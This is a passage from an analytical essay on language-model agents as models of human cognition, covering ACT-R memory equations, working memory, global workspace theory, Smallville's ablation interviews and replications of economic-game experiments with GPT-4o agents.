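B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−0.5),

where tⱼ is the time since the memory's jth use and the sum includes every use. The total activation A adds the influence of the current situation. Retrieving the memory takes a time

T = F · e^(−A),

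where F is a constant that researchers estimate from human data.

In the earlier example, Maria tidied her room 1 hour ago and asked Klaus out 48 hours ago, and each memory has had one use. Measured in hours, B is ln(1) = 0 for the first memory and ln(48^−0.5) ≈ −1.94 for the second. If they are otherwise equal, ACT-R predicts that the older one takes e^1.94, or about 6.9, times as long to retrieve. Smallville gives them recency values of 0.995 and 0.786 but doesn't predict retrieval times. The program's running time depends on the computer and the length of the prompt, not on how long ago the memory was last used.

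The two curves also have different shapes:

| Time since the only use | Smallville's recency | ACT-R's t^−0.5 | ACT-R's retrieval time, compared with 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 hours | 0.786 | 0.144 | 6.9 times |
| 30 days | 0.027 | 0.037 | 27 times |
| 1 year | Practically 0 | 0.011 | 94 times |

Smallville's recency score falls by the same fraction every hour, while ACT-R's curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, as human forgetting does. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler found that the chance of a word appearing in a newspaper headline falls in much the same way as time passes since it last appeared. ACT-R's equation therefore roughly tracks how likely people are to need a piece of information again.

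Frequency matters only in ACT-R. If Maria has thought about Klaus once an hour for the past ten hours, the sum is about 5.0, compared with 1 for a memory she used only once, an hour ago, so she should retrieve the Klaus memory five times as fast. Smallville's recency score depends only on the last retrieval, so both memories get 0.995.

The rest of the retrieval process is closer in the two kinds of system. According to Laird, ACT-R and Soar combine a memory's history, how well it matches the request, and activation that spreads from the contents of working memory. Smallville's relevance score plays a similar role to the match and the spreading activation. But ACT-R also adds random noise, so the same request can have different results, and it returns one chunk, while Smallville returns as many sentences as fit in the prompt. ACT-R has no equivalent of the language model's rating of how poignant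 an event was.

A programmer could replace Smallville's recency score with ACT-R's equation in one line of code. Predicting reaction times would also require a rule for converting scores into seconds and a test of those predictions against human data.

People can also judge their own memory, as when they feel that they know a name but can't produce it. Laird suggests that an architecture could support some of this by passing a retrieved memory's activation to the agent as a sign of how much to trust it. In Smallville, the prompt contains the retrieved sentences without their scores, so a memory that barely made the list looks the same as one that ranked first.

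### The context window and human working memory

Vezhnevets and colleagues identify an agent's working memory with the text that conditions its next action and, citing Baddeley, describe it as limited in capacity. They use this limit to explain why people don't keep their routines constantly in mind. Doing so would leave no room for anything else, so it makes more sense to store a routine and retrieve it when needed.

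A model's context window can hold far more than human working memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put human working memory at seven items or fewer, while the context window of Claude Opus 5.5 holds a million tokens. Upreti and colleagues report that models handle far less text effectively than their advertised limits suggest. Even so, an agent could keep all its routines in its prompt and still have room for the day's events.

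Exceeding the limit also has different effects. Remembering six digits slowed the reasoning of Baddeley and Hitch's students, but nothing in an agent's design would make six extra digits in its prompt slow its reasoning. People gradually forget material they don't rehearse, whereas text in a prompt stays exact until the call ends. It is then lost unless the program copies it into the next prompt.

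Because of this pasting, Sumers and colleagues prefer to place working memory in the program. They define it as the variables that persist between model calls, only some of which appear in the prompt. This is closer to Soar's unlimited working memory than to ACT-R's few buffers, so a designer who wants an agent to make the errors people make faces the same difficulty as a psychologist who uses Soar.

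### The same model in every box

In the dual-route model of reading, one box looks up whole words and another applies rules for turning letters into sounds. They fail in different ways because they work differently. In an agent, each module's prompt contains different text and ends with a different question, but the same network runs nearly all the modules.

A researcher can still damage the stores separately, by deleting Alice's memories without changing her persona or the reverse. This easily produces something like a double dissociation. Her mental processes are harder to separate, because replacing the language model with a weaker one is likely to impair both her grasp of the situation and her decision.

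Removing a process may not remove the ability either. If the program skips the question about Alice's situation, the final call still continues a text about a hungry woman whose friend wants the apple, and the network may infer the situation while producing the continuation. Psychologists who reason from brain damage usually assume that no other part has taken over the lost function, but in an agent another call can take it over immediately.

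The other structural difference concerns what the network learned in training. If θ stands for the weights, component i produces its output by a draw

zⁱ ~ p_θ(· | fⁱ(inputs)).

The arrows in the agent's diagram show each component's inputs but leave out the parameters θ, which all the components share. A missing arrow in a psychological diagram is a claim that information doesn't pass between two components, whereas in an agent's diagram it means only that the code doesn't copy text from one to the other.

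Suppose a designer builds an agent that plays a country doctor in 1840. None of her memories mentions germs, and no arrow in the design carries modern medicine into any module. Her perception module may still describe a wound as infected with bacteria, her planner may have her boil the instruments, and her reflection module may infer that she values hygiene. The knowledge in all three modules came from the language model's weights, even though the modules seem to support one another.

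The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that some parts of the human mind shut out general knowledge. For example, in one illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A prompted perception module, by contrast, has access to everything in the model's weights, but other modules can affect it only through text that the code puts in its prompt.

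Running modules as separate model calls helps experimenters. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) notes that designers specify exactly how calls communicate, whereas information inside a single network may reach the same place by several routes.

Shared knowledge can be realistic. A person perceives, plans and talks with the same common sense, and a model of a person in which only the planner knew that tables are inedible would be very odd. Shared knowledge becomes a problem when the character should not have it, and rearranging the modules cannot keep it out.

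### Little people in the boxes

Critics complained that Baddeley and Hitch's central executive was a homunculus, a little person inside the head whose own abilities need explaining. If a theory of vision has a homunculus watch the pictures that the eyes send in, someone then has to explain how the homunculus sees, and so on without end. The complaint fits prompted agents even better. Vezhnevets and colleagues call components sub-agents, and the component that judges Alice's situation has to understand English and know how friends treat each other, which are among the abilities that a model of Alice ought to explain.

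The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi in 1961, pointing out that the regress begins only if the homunculus does everything the whole person does. If some of the work happens elsewhere, the homunculus has less to do, and a later theory can divide its work further.

Daniel Dennett developed this reply in *Brainstorms* (1978). He argued that a theorist may describe the mind as a committee of specialists, provided that each is less intelligent than the whole and is itself made up of even less intelligent ones. The specialists at the bottom only have to remember whether to answer yes or no, so a machine can replace them. ACT-R follows this pattern, since neither the rule that requests a fact about 3 and 4 nor the rule that presses the 7 key can add.

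Most components of a prompted agent are no simpler than the whole agent, because they call the same language model. The component that judges Alice's situation could also write a sonnet, or play the whole of Alice, if its prompt ended with a different question. Dividing her into more components only adds calls to that model.

A defender could answer that Dennett's condition applies to the job, not to the model that does it. Judging a situation takes less ability than being Alice, even if the network is capable of more. A researcher could test this by replacing the model in that box with smaller and smaller ones, and finally with a few lines of code, until the agent's behaviour changed. Where a simpler replacement works as well, the box represents a real division of labour. Concordia's hunger component, which has three fixed sentences, is already simple enough to meet Dennett's condition.

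The regress does end, because a language model consists of a very large number of simple arithmetical operations, none of which understands anything. But the breakdown into simple operations happens inside the network, and the boxes in the agent's diagram contribute nothing to it. To learn how Alice recognises that a friend is counting on her, a researcher would have to study the network.

### A global workspace made of prompts

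Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, is a leading theory of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue, based on the layout of language agents, that if the theory is correct, it would be easy to build a language agent that has experiences.

In global workspace theory, another box-and-arrow model, many specialised modules work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and their outputs compete for a place in a central workspace. The workspace broadcasts whatever gets in to the other modules, and that is what the person is conscious of. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, for example, people's experience switches back and forth between the two, as if only one could be in the workspace at a time.

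Engineers have used the same layout without claiming anything about experience. In Hu and Ying's *Unified Mind Model* (2025), a working memory gathers information into a structured prompt, and a language model uses the prompt to make a decision, which specialist modules receive and act on.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduce the theory to four conditions, which they consider necessary and sufficient for consciousness if it is true:

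1. The system contains modules that work in parallel.
2. What the modules produce competes to enter a workspace, and both the modules and the current contents of the workspace influence which items win.
3. The workspace keeps these items and works on them, partly to make them consistent.
4. It broadcasts the results to enough of the modules.

They do not require a limit on the size of the workspace. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of more, not unconscious. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, also doubts that an AI system would need a limited-capacity workspace. A context window of a million tokens may therefore meet the requirements for a workspace even if it is a poor model of human working memory.

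Smallville's agents don't qualify because their perceptions, beliefs and plans all go into one memory stream without competing to get in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose rearranging the same parts so that perceptions go into one module, beliefs into another, and desires and plans into a third. Each module rates its own contents. At intervals, code picks the ten most striking perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on importance, relevance and recency. Only these 50 items can enter the workspace, which forms plans, chooses an action and sends the results back. This arrangement would not require retraining the language model.

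Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that a network of a few neurons could satisfy similar conditions, although hardly anyone would call it conscious. They also consider the objection that the theory was meant to separate conscious from unconscious information within one person, not conscious beings from unconscious ones. Both objections suggest that the conditions are missing something, and the candidates they examine include the ability to think, agency and a point of view. They argue that language agents already have these or could easily acquire them, while a handful of neurons could not.

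Using one model in every box raises a further difficulty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept a single language model doing nearly all the processing, but the competition is then just a sorting step between texts that one network has rated. The network may also have a workspace of its own. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) discusses a structure, found in the middle layers of a large language model, that resembles the human workspace in several ways. If that structure is a workspace, each box in the agent's diagram contains one, and it is unclear whether the workspace made of prompts adds anything. The commentary is still cautious, in part because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, though a memory stream might supply something like that memory.

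In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes the assumption that the theory applies to machines. The evidence for it comes from humans and, at most, other vertebrates. Even if everything people experience passes through a workspace, other possible minds might work differently. An octopus, for instance, does much of its processing in separate parts of its body. Schwitzgebel adds that, on the simplest version of the theory, a self-driving car with several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub would be conscious. Anyone who doubts that such a car would be conscious must also doubt that version of the theory.

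## Experiments that remove modules and ask people to judge the result

If reflection and planning help an agent, it should be less convincing without them. Park and colleagues tested this by interviewing the inhabitants of Smallville with some of their modules disabled. Their experiment is the best-known ablation of a language-model agent. Later researchers have run similar ablations, often replacing the human judges with a language model.

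### The interviews

The interview had 25 questions, five for each of five abilities:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Describe your typical weekday |
| Memory | Who is running for mayor? |
| Plans | What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow? |
| Reactions | Your breakfast is burning! What would you do? |
| Reflection | Which person you met recently would you spend time with, and why? |

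Four versions of each agent answered. The first could use everything in the memory stream, the second had no access to reflections, and the third had no access to reflections or plans. The fourth had no access to the stream, which is roughly how researchers had built such agents until then.

Crowdworkers supplied a fifth set of answers. For each of the 25 characters, a different worker watched a replay of the character's two days, looked through its memory stream and answered in its voice. The lead author checked one answer from each worker for basic quality and had other workers redo the answers for four characters.

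The judges were 100 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Each watched a replay of one agent's life and could read its memory stream. They then saw one question of each kind, with the answers from all five conditions, and ranked the conditions from most to least believable.

Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed for players of online games. They treated the five conditions as players and each judge's ranking as a game. The last column below is calculated from the ratings, as explained in the next part.

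| Source of the answers | Rating | How often the full agent should rank higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 | |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 | 69% |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| Agent without anything from the memory stream | 21.21 | 93% |

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent with no memories.

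Some of the answers show what the missing modules contributed. Abigail Chen described Rajiv Patel's enthusiasm for poetry and art when she had her observations, but denied knowing him without them, although they had met. Maria Lopez had talked with Wolfgang many times, but without reflections she didn't know what to get him for his birthday. With reflections, she suggested books or software related to mathematical music composition.

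### Eight standard deviations

Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom ratings as eight standard deviations. For comparison, men are on average about two standard deviations taller than women. If judgments of the two agents were really eight standard deviations apart, almost nobody would have preferred the agent without memories.

The figure is misleading because it comes from dividing the gap by σ, a number that TrueSkill gives with every rating. According to Microsoft, σ expresses uncertainty about a player's skill. It generally shrinks as the player completes more games, so a gap of many σ means that one condition is almost certainly better than the other, but not necessarily much better. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin a million times and gets 51% heads can be practically certain that the coin is biased, because the result is 20 standard errors from an even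 split. The bias is still tiny. (The arithmetic also seems to be off. The gap is 8.68 and each σ is about 0.7, which gives roughly 12.)

A different number, β, describes how much results vary. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, assume that a player's performance changes from game to game, following a bell curve with standard deviation β around the player's skill. The probability that A beats B is then

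P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is a rating and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The documentation for a Python package, also called *TrueSkill*, gives a default β of 25/6, or about 4.17. The win rates in the table assume that Park and colleagues used this default. They probably did, since their five ratings average 25.3 and the default starting rating is 25.

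The formula gives the full agent a Φ(8.68 / 5.98) = Φ(1.45), or 93%, chance of being preferred to the agent without memories. The gap is large, at about two β, but about one judge in fourteen would still prefer the agent without memories. Reflection makes a smaller difference, and the agent without it should win almost a third of the time against the full agent.

By the same calculation, an agent with observations and plans should beat one with only observations 58% of the time. An agent with only observations should beat one with no memories 77% of the time. A plain record of events therefore seems to contribute more to the agents' believability than either planning or reflection.

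### What the interviews leave open

Modules were disabled only for the interviews. All four versions answered from the memories of a single two-day run, in which every agent had all its modules. The version "without planning" had therefore spent two days following plans, and its memories included observations of a sensible schedule.

Park and colleagues chose this design because separate runs would have diverged, leaving judges to compare agents with different lives. They expect the true differences to be larger than the measured ones. That is plausible for planning, because an agent without it ate three lunches in a row. It is less clear for reflection, because mistaken reflections could build up over a longer run and make the full agent worse.

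In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) attributes to the experiment a result that Park and colleagues do not report, which is that removing reflection made the agents' behaviour degenerate into repetitive responses without context within 48 simulated hours. Every agent in the simulation had reflection throughout, and in the interviews the version without it ranked second, ahead of the crowdworkers. The closest thing in the paper to Du's description is the example of repeated lunches, which illustrates the lack of planning. The simulation covered two days, although Du credits the town with months of coherent social behaviour.

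Park and colleagues disabled the three modules cumulatively, so they tested only four of the eight possible combinations. None of the versions they tested had reflection without planning, so the experiment doesn't show how much planning adds to an agent that reflects.

Some questions also favoured the full agent. For example, a version without access to its plans can only guess what it will be doing at ten the next day. The ratings combine all five kinds of question, so reflection may have helped mainly with the questions written to require it.

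The agents' win over the crowdworkers needs similar caution, because a good novelist might have beaten the agents. The workers were answering as a stranger whose life they had just watched, and Park and colleagues meant the comparison only as a check on basic competence.

### News of the party and the election

Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents at the end of the two-day run, which used the modules together. Thirteen knew about Isabella's party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy for mayor.

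The agents also got to know one another. Among the 300 possible pairs of the 25 agents, the share in which both agents knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. The designers had given Isabella the intention to hold a party and Maria a crush on Klaus. Maria then helped decorate the café and invited Klaus, and both came to the party, none of which the designers had scripted.

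The experiment had no second town in which the agents lacked a module, so we can't tell from these results which modules they needed to spread the news. They may not have needed reflection. When Isabella tells another agent about the party, the conversation enters that agent's memory stream as an observation, and that agent only has to retrieve it later to pass the news on.

### Later ablations

Removing a module usually shortens the prompt, and an agent might get worse simply because the model has less text to work with. *Staying In Character* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of agents that play characters from books. Each stored fact has a label showing which characters know it. An agent should answer questions about what its character knows and refuse the others. The agents refused correctly 81.2% of the time when the labels were used, and 49.8% when the facts were kept but the labels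 were ignored.

They also tried assigning the labels at random. A combined score for answering and refusing was 73.3 with the correct labels, 52.6 with no labels and 41.6 with random ones. The facts were the same in all three cases, so the benefit came from correct labels. Park and colleagues could have made a similar comparison by giving some agents another character's reflections.

A module can change agents' behaviour noticeably while barely changing ratings of their overall believability. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), three evaluators scored the simulated days of eight agents from 0 to 5. Agents with an emotion module scored 4.36 for emotional naturalness, compared with 3.65 for a version modelled on Smallville's agents, but the credibility scores were closer, at 4.37 and 4.21. After a failed declaration of love, agents with the module stayed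 unhappy for longer than agents without it, which soon cheered up.

Other researchers have had people judge a module's output directly. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) had three annotators per case rate the information that different memory designs retrieved. The complete memory scored highest for relevance and about as high as the best alternative for informativeness. This tests retrieval more precisely than an interview does, though an agent can still make poor use of relevant information.

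### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model instead. In *Sentipolis* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 scored agents whose emotions fade over time and influence what they remember and say. Removing the fading lowered believability by 1.22 points, and disconnecting emotion from memory and speech lowered continuity by 1.72 points. However, every removal raised the scores for empathy and for following social rules, a drawback of the modules that an experimenter who measured only believability would have missed.

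*MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) gives agents an invented past. A language model starts from a sentence such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York" and works out the historical background for each year of the person's life, then the milestones that led to the present, then the periods between them. It writes memories at three levels of detail. The scientist, Elena, has 8 summaries of periods in her life, 18 memories of recurring events (such as working in the laboratory during her doctorate) and 3 detailed episodes. When she answers a question, the program retrieves the memories that seem relevant.

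Tang and Guo removed these parts one at a time and put 2,500 questions to agents with 50 different personas. Two language models scored the answers from 1 to 5. Without the detailed episodes, the agents did worst at choosing plausible actions, speaking in character and justifying their decisions. They were least consistent with their personas without the summaries of life periods. Removing the historical background or the milestones also lowered most scores. In those two tests, the program rebuilt the agents' memories without the removed part, so these agents, unlike the Smallville agents without planning, had never used it.

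No people took part in the evaluation, and one example suggests why that matters. An agent with a full set of memories, playing a Texan truck driver, was asked to retell a comedy routine and said that every line "landed like a hammer on a fence post". Tang and Guo praise the simile as specific to rural Texas, but an agent with only a short written backstory used exactly the same words. The phrase probably came from the language model's associations with Texan truck drivers, not from the memories.

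Tang and Guo also interpret their scores in a way that makes the theory hard to contradict. With GPT-5.4-Mini, their agents scored higher than five alternatives on four of the benchmark's five tasks, which they take as evidence of human-likeness. Their agents came last on the fifth task, which measures whether an agent stays civil when provoked, and Tang and Guo attribute that result to human-likeness too.

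Instructions to the judge can impose their own standard. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) includes a prompt for rating agents' memories from 1 to 5 on their quality and whether they can be distinguished from human ones. Its descriptions of scores 4 and 5 are effectively identical. The judge must also assess whether an agent's reflections match its demographic background, which may lead it to prefer a stereotype to a realistic person.

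In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, the agents judge one another. Eight agents running on GPT-4 play a game based on the television show *Survivor*, in which they vote out one player per round and the eliminated players choose the winner. Some agents have a module for setting goals, some have one for working out what other players think, and others have both or neither. The experiment therefore covers every combination of these two modules, whereas the Smallville experiment covered only some combinations of its own. All the agents keep memory and reflection.

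Over 23 games, the modules made no significant difference to how long an agent survived (p = 0.48). But Thudium and colleagues read the games and judged that agents with goals had more coherent strategies. Coherent reasoning may have had little influence on the other players' votes.

Personas had a clearer effect. When three charismatic agents played three aloof ones, a charismatic agent won 82% of 17 games. When two charismatic agents played four aloof ones, a charismatic agent won 7 of 21 games, the share expected by chance. A persona's effect therefore depended on who else was playing. A judge who interviewed each agent separately could not have found this out.

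### Believable characters and accurate models

Believability depends on what a judge expects. *An Appraisal-Based Chain-Of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents* (2023) measures it by asking players to rate four statements, including that the agent's behaviour was human-like and that its reactions were natural. Players could agree with both statements even if the character resembled no one they had ever met.

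Some errors make an agent both less believable and less accurate. Abigail wrongly denied knowing Rajiv, and judges who had read her memory stream could tell. The Smallville ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that the memory stream makes past events available later, which is the minimum a memory should do. They are weaker evidence that the modules called reflection and planning work as those abilities do in people, because judges rated only the answers.

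Believability also doesn't establish accuracy, because it is too easy to achieve. Five of the twelve agents Isabella invited came to her party, and three or nine would have been just as believable. Checking whether five is realistic would require data on real parties. Isabella herself is invented, so she can't be checked against a real person.

A more accurate agent could receive a lower rating. Real people forget their neighbours' names, change their minds for no clear reason and give dull answers to interviewers. Judges might rate an agent that did the same below a more articulate one, just as they preferred three of the four versions of the Smallville agents to the crowdworkers.

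## Replications of experiments on human groups

Published experiments provide the records of real behaviour that Smallville lacked. Cross and colleagues used two of them to choose the components of agents built in Concordia with the language model GPT-4o. They put the agents through each experiment and applied the original statistical tests. They started with a simple agent that only summarised its observations, assessed its situation and decided what to do. If it didn't behave as people had, they added components. They considered an agent validated when it showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the human one.

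### Punishing a selfish stranger

In 2016 Jordan, Hoffman, Bloom and Rand reported that people who pay to punish selfishness gain trust and deserve it. In the version that the agents played, one player has $10 and gives nothing to another. A third player, who has lost nothing, can pay $2 to reduce the selfish player's winnings by $6. A newcomer, the Chooser, learns what the third player did and decides how much money to send to that player. The experimenter triples the amount, and the third player decides how much to return.

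Agents without personas punished the selfish player every time. To get more varied behavior, Cross and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, write 40 personas, including a charity director who believes in karma and a ruthless executive "focused solely on personal gain".

With personas alone, Choosers sent punishers about as much as they sent everyone else (N = 100). The paper gives two p-values for this comparison, 0.572 and 0.896, and neither is significant. Cross and colleagues then added a theory-of-mind component, a prompt about what kind of person the other player is and how they might respond. Choosers now sent punishers 22% more (N = 400).

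| Average share of the money | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

People sent punishers 36% more, a larger increase than the agents showed. But the amounts people sent also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, compared with 14 for the agents. Relative to this variation, the agents' effect was larger, at about 0.63 standard deviations compared with 0.44 for people.

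Personas alone were enough to reproduce the other finding, that punishers return more money. Cross and colleagues attribute this to the language model having learned stable, prosocial character traits. However, the persona prompt for this experiment also stated each agent's "cooperation tendency", so an agent described as cooperative presumably both punished more and returned more. The result shows that GPT-4o can play a character consistently across decisions, but it doesn't explain why trustworthy people are more likely to punish.

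### Gossip and exclusion

The second experiment, which Feinberg, Willer and Schultz published in 2014, is a public goods game. Each of four players gets 10 points per round and can put some of them into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally, so players get back only half a point for each point they contribute. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. Players get new partners after every round.

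Participants played six rounds of each of three versions of the game. The basic version had no additional rules. In the gossip version, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. In the ostracism version, they could also vote before each round to exclude a group member, and two votes kept that person out of the round.

People contributed more with gossip than in the basic version, and most with ostracism. Their contributions fell from round to round in the basic and gossip versions but rose in the ostracism version. Cross and colleagues counted these results as six effects (three comparisons between versions and three trends over time). Agents with personas and theory of mind reproduced three of the six. Gossip and ostracism each raised their contributions above the basic level, and their contributions rose over time with ostracism.

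Cross and colleagues had two ideas about what was missing. One was a strategy prompt about maximising long-term earnings, and the other was a prompt asking how the agent felt. The table gives the average number of points contributed over six rounds, out of a possible 60:

| | Basic | Gossip | Ostracism | Human effects reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 | |
| Agents with neither persona nor theory of mind | 24.5 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 3 |
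| Agents with both | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 3 |
| Both, plus emotion | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 | 3 |
| Both, plus strategy | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 | 5 |

With the strategy prompt, the agents matched the human pattern except in the gossip version, where people's contributions declined and the agents' stayed flat. With the emotion prompt, contributions rose over time in all three versions, and the agents gave more with gossip alone than with ostracism, the opposite of what people did. Using both prompts produced much the same result as using the strategy prompt alone.

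Cross and colleagues conclude that personas and theory of mind were important here too, but agents without either reproduced the same three effects. The tables also identify no version that had the strategy prompt but neither of these components, so they can't show whether the fourth and fifth effects depended on personas or theory of mind.

### From a necessary prompt to a human cause

Cross and colleagues argue that comparing agents in this way can "test specific hypotheses about the cognitive mechanisms underlying social behavior". If so, their results suggest that people trust punishers because they think about what punishers are like, and that contributions decline because people work out how to earn more. Both explanations are plausible, but the prompts come close to describing the behaviour they are meant to explain.

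The strategy prompt includes an instruction to focus on "selfishly maximizing your own earnings" and a question about whether to cooperate more or less in later rounds, depending on which version of the game the agent is playing. The agents had failed to show changes over the rounds and a difference between conditions. Similarly, the theory-of-mind prompt directs Choosers to consider the other player's past actions, of which they knew only whether the player had punished. An agent that responds to such prompts may only be following instructions.

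Instructions of this kind can have very large effects. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran a public goods game in which agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. Adding the sentence "You take the option that leaves you the most credits" lowered that share by 78.6 percentage points. All 26 wordings of the sentence lowered it, so the effect is reliable, but it does little to explain why people stop cooperating.

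Components with the same name also had different prompts in the two experiments. In the punishment experiment, the strategy prompt asked only for the best strategy for reward and did not mention selfishness. The gossip agents had a second theory-of-mind prompt, about how others would react to them, and their persona prompt did not state a cooperation tendency. Cross and colleagues describe the same architecture as succeeding in both experiments, but an agent's behaviour depends on the wording of its prompts.

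Adding components until the result fits can also make an irrelevant component look necessary. If each of five irrelevant prompts independently had a 20% chance of producing the missing effects, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Cross and colleagues did have reasons for trying strategy and emotion, but in the published proceedings version they acknowledge that their hand-written prompts are "degrees of freedom" that may limit how well the results generalise.

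Even if a simulation matched the human results perfectly, the match would not establish what caused those results in people, for the reason Piccinini and Craver gave about box-and-arrow diagrams. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, repeat an example of Craver's: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. They therefore want researchers who claim to explain a result to state which parts of the simulation correspond to which processes in people.

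Records of what the agents did can at least rule out some explanations. In another experiment, Liu, Shang and colleagues tested whether cooperation spreads by imitation by giving agents the sentence "You tend to do what the people around you were doing". Contributions rose by 1.76 credits, but they were already higher in the first period, before any agent had seen what others contributed, so the sentence did not raise them by making cooperation spread from one agent to another.

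The same check would be useful for the Choosers. If the theory-of-mind module works as its name suggests, replacing a punisher's record with a non-punisher's should change the module's description of that player, and the new description should change how much the Chooser sends. Copying the description into an agent that lacks the module would separately test whether the description affects the amount.

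### Experiments that the model has read about

Both human studies appeared years before OpenAI trained GPT-4o, and the agents' prompts mention the Trust Game and the public goods game by name. GPT-4o may therefore have reproduced results it had learned from papers. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that simply having a language model play the Prisoner's Dilemma, another well-known test of cooperation, isn't valid because the model has "read" countless papers about it. They report that many researchers would accept such an experiment if a different cover story hid the game but kept the incentives.

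A more revealing test changes the incentives so that the familiar behaviour is no longer advantageous. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with the ultimatum game. One player offers a second player a share of 100 points, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers below about a third, although accepting would earn them more. In the changed version, the second player got 40 points for refusing, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it.

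Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing those would have earned it 7 and 3 more points. It used the human threshold even though a different one was correct for these payoffs. Only one of the twelve models used the correct threshold. Qwen3-32B also defected in 32% of final rounds in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Bin Tareaf had altered so that cooperating always gave a higher payoff. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game because they no longer need to fear retaliation.

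These models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to GPT-4o or the leading models of 2026. The gossip experiment would allow a similar test. If the experimenter multiplied the common fund by five instead of two, each contributed point would return 1.25 points to the agent that gave it, and a selfish agent should contribute everything. If contributions still fell from round to round, the agents would probably be repeating the textbook pattern.

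### Other models and other wordings

A prompt that is necessary for GPT-4o might be unnecessary for another model, or might work only when worded a certain way. Several 2026 studies test this in similar games, but not in the gossip experiment itself.

Liu, Shang and colleagues compared five one-sentence rules across four models, with 26 wordings of each rule. The rule about maximising money had the strongest effect in every model, but their conclusions about the other four rules depended on the model. Half the wordings of a rule about disliking unequal outcomes raised contributions, and the other half lowered them. A rule about matching what one expects others to contribute lost about two-thirds of its effect when they moved it from the end of the agent's profile to near the beginning, a choice of position that psychological theories don't cover.

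The format of a persona can matter just as much. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described the same strategic player in prose, in bullet points and in a table. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice of format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but changed another model's by only 1 point. Ye and colleagues recommend stronger checks for claims about causes than for simulations that only suggest ideas.

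Some differences between agents and people recur across models. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models started near the human level of contribution, about half of what a player has. People's contributions then fall to about 15% by the tenth round. None of the models matched that decline, and seven finished higher than they had started. Cross's agents showed a similar difference from people before they received the strategy prompt. That prompt may have corrected a general tendency of language models to cooperate too much, rather than supplying a process that people use.

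In two studies, agents punished one another but often didn't respond to punishment as people do. Allowing players to pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. When Liu, Shang and colleagues gave agents a rule that made them readier to punish, the agents punished more than three times as often. They contributed in a slightly smaller share of decisions, although the average amount they contributed rose.

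### Parsimony and new predictions

Cross and colleagues defend their method as simple and as a source of new predictions. They started with the simplest agent and added a component only when the agent failed, and they argue that further complexity would obscure more than it explained. This approach protects against agents with a dozen unexamined modules, but the number of components is a poor measure of simplicity when one component can be a paragraph of instructions and all of them call a language model trained on much of the psychological literature.

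Cross and colleagues' first prediction concerns punishment that nobody else will learn about. When the agents knew that the Chooser would see their decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when they knew it would stay private. The researchers attribute the difference of about 16 points to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to a sincere wish to enforce fairness.

Testing this prediction on people was left to future work. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and language models played the same third-party punishment game for 60 trials. That design could be adapted to test the prediction directly by making some trials public and others private.

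Cross and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found that people behave more generously when others are watching and that some still punish in private, so the direction of the effect is not very surprising. The percentages are more specific, but they depend on the 40 personas that Claude wrote. If more of the personas had been ruthless executives, fewer agents would probably have punished in either condition, so 48.9% does not measure how many people care about fairness.

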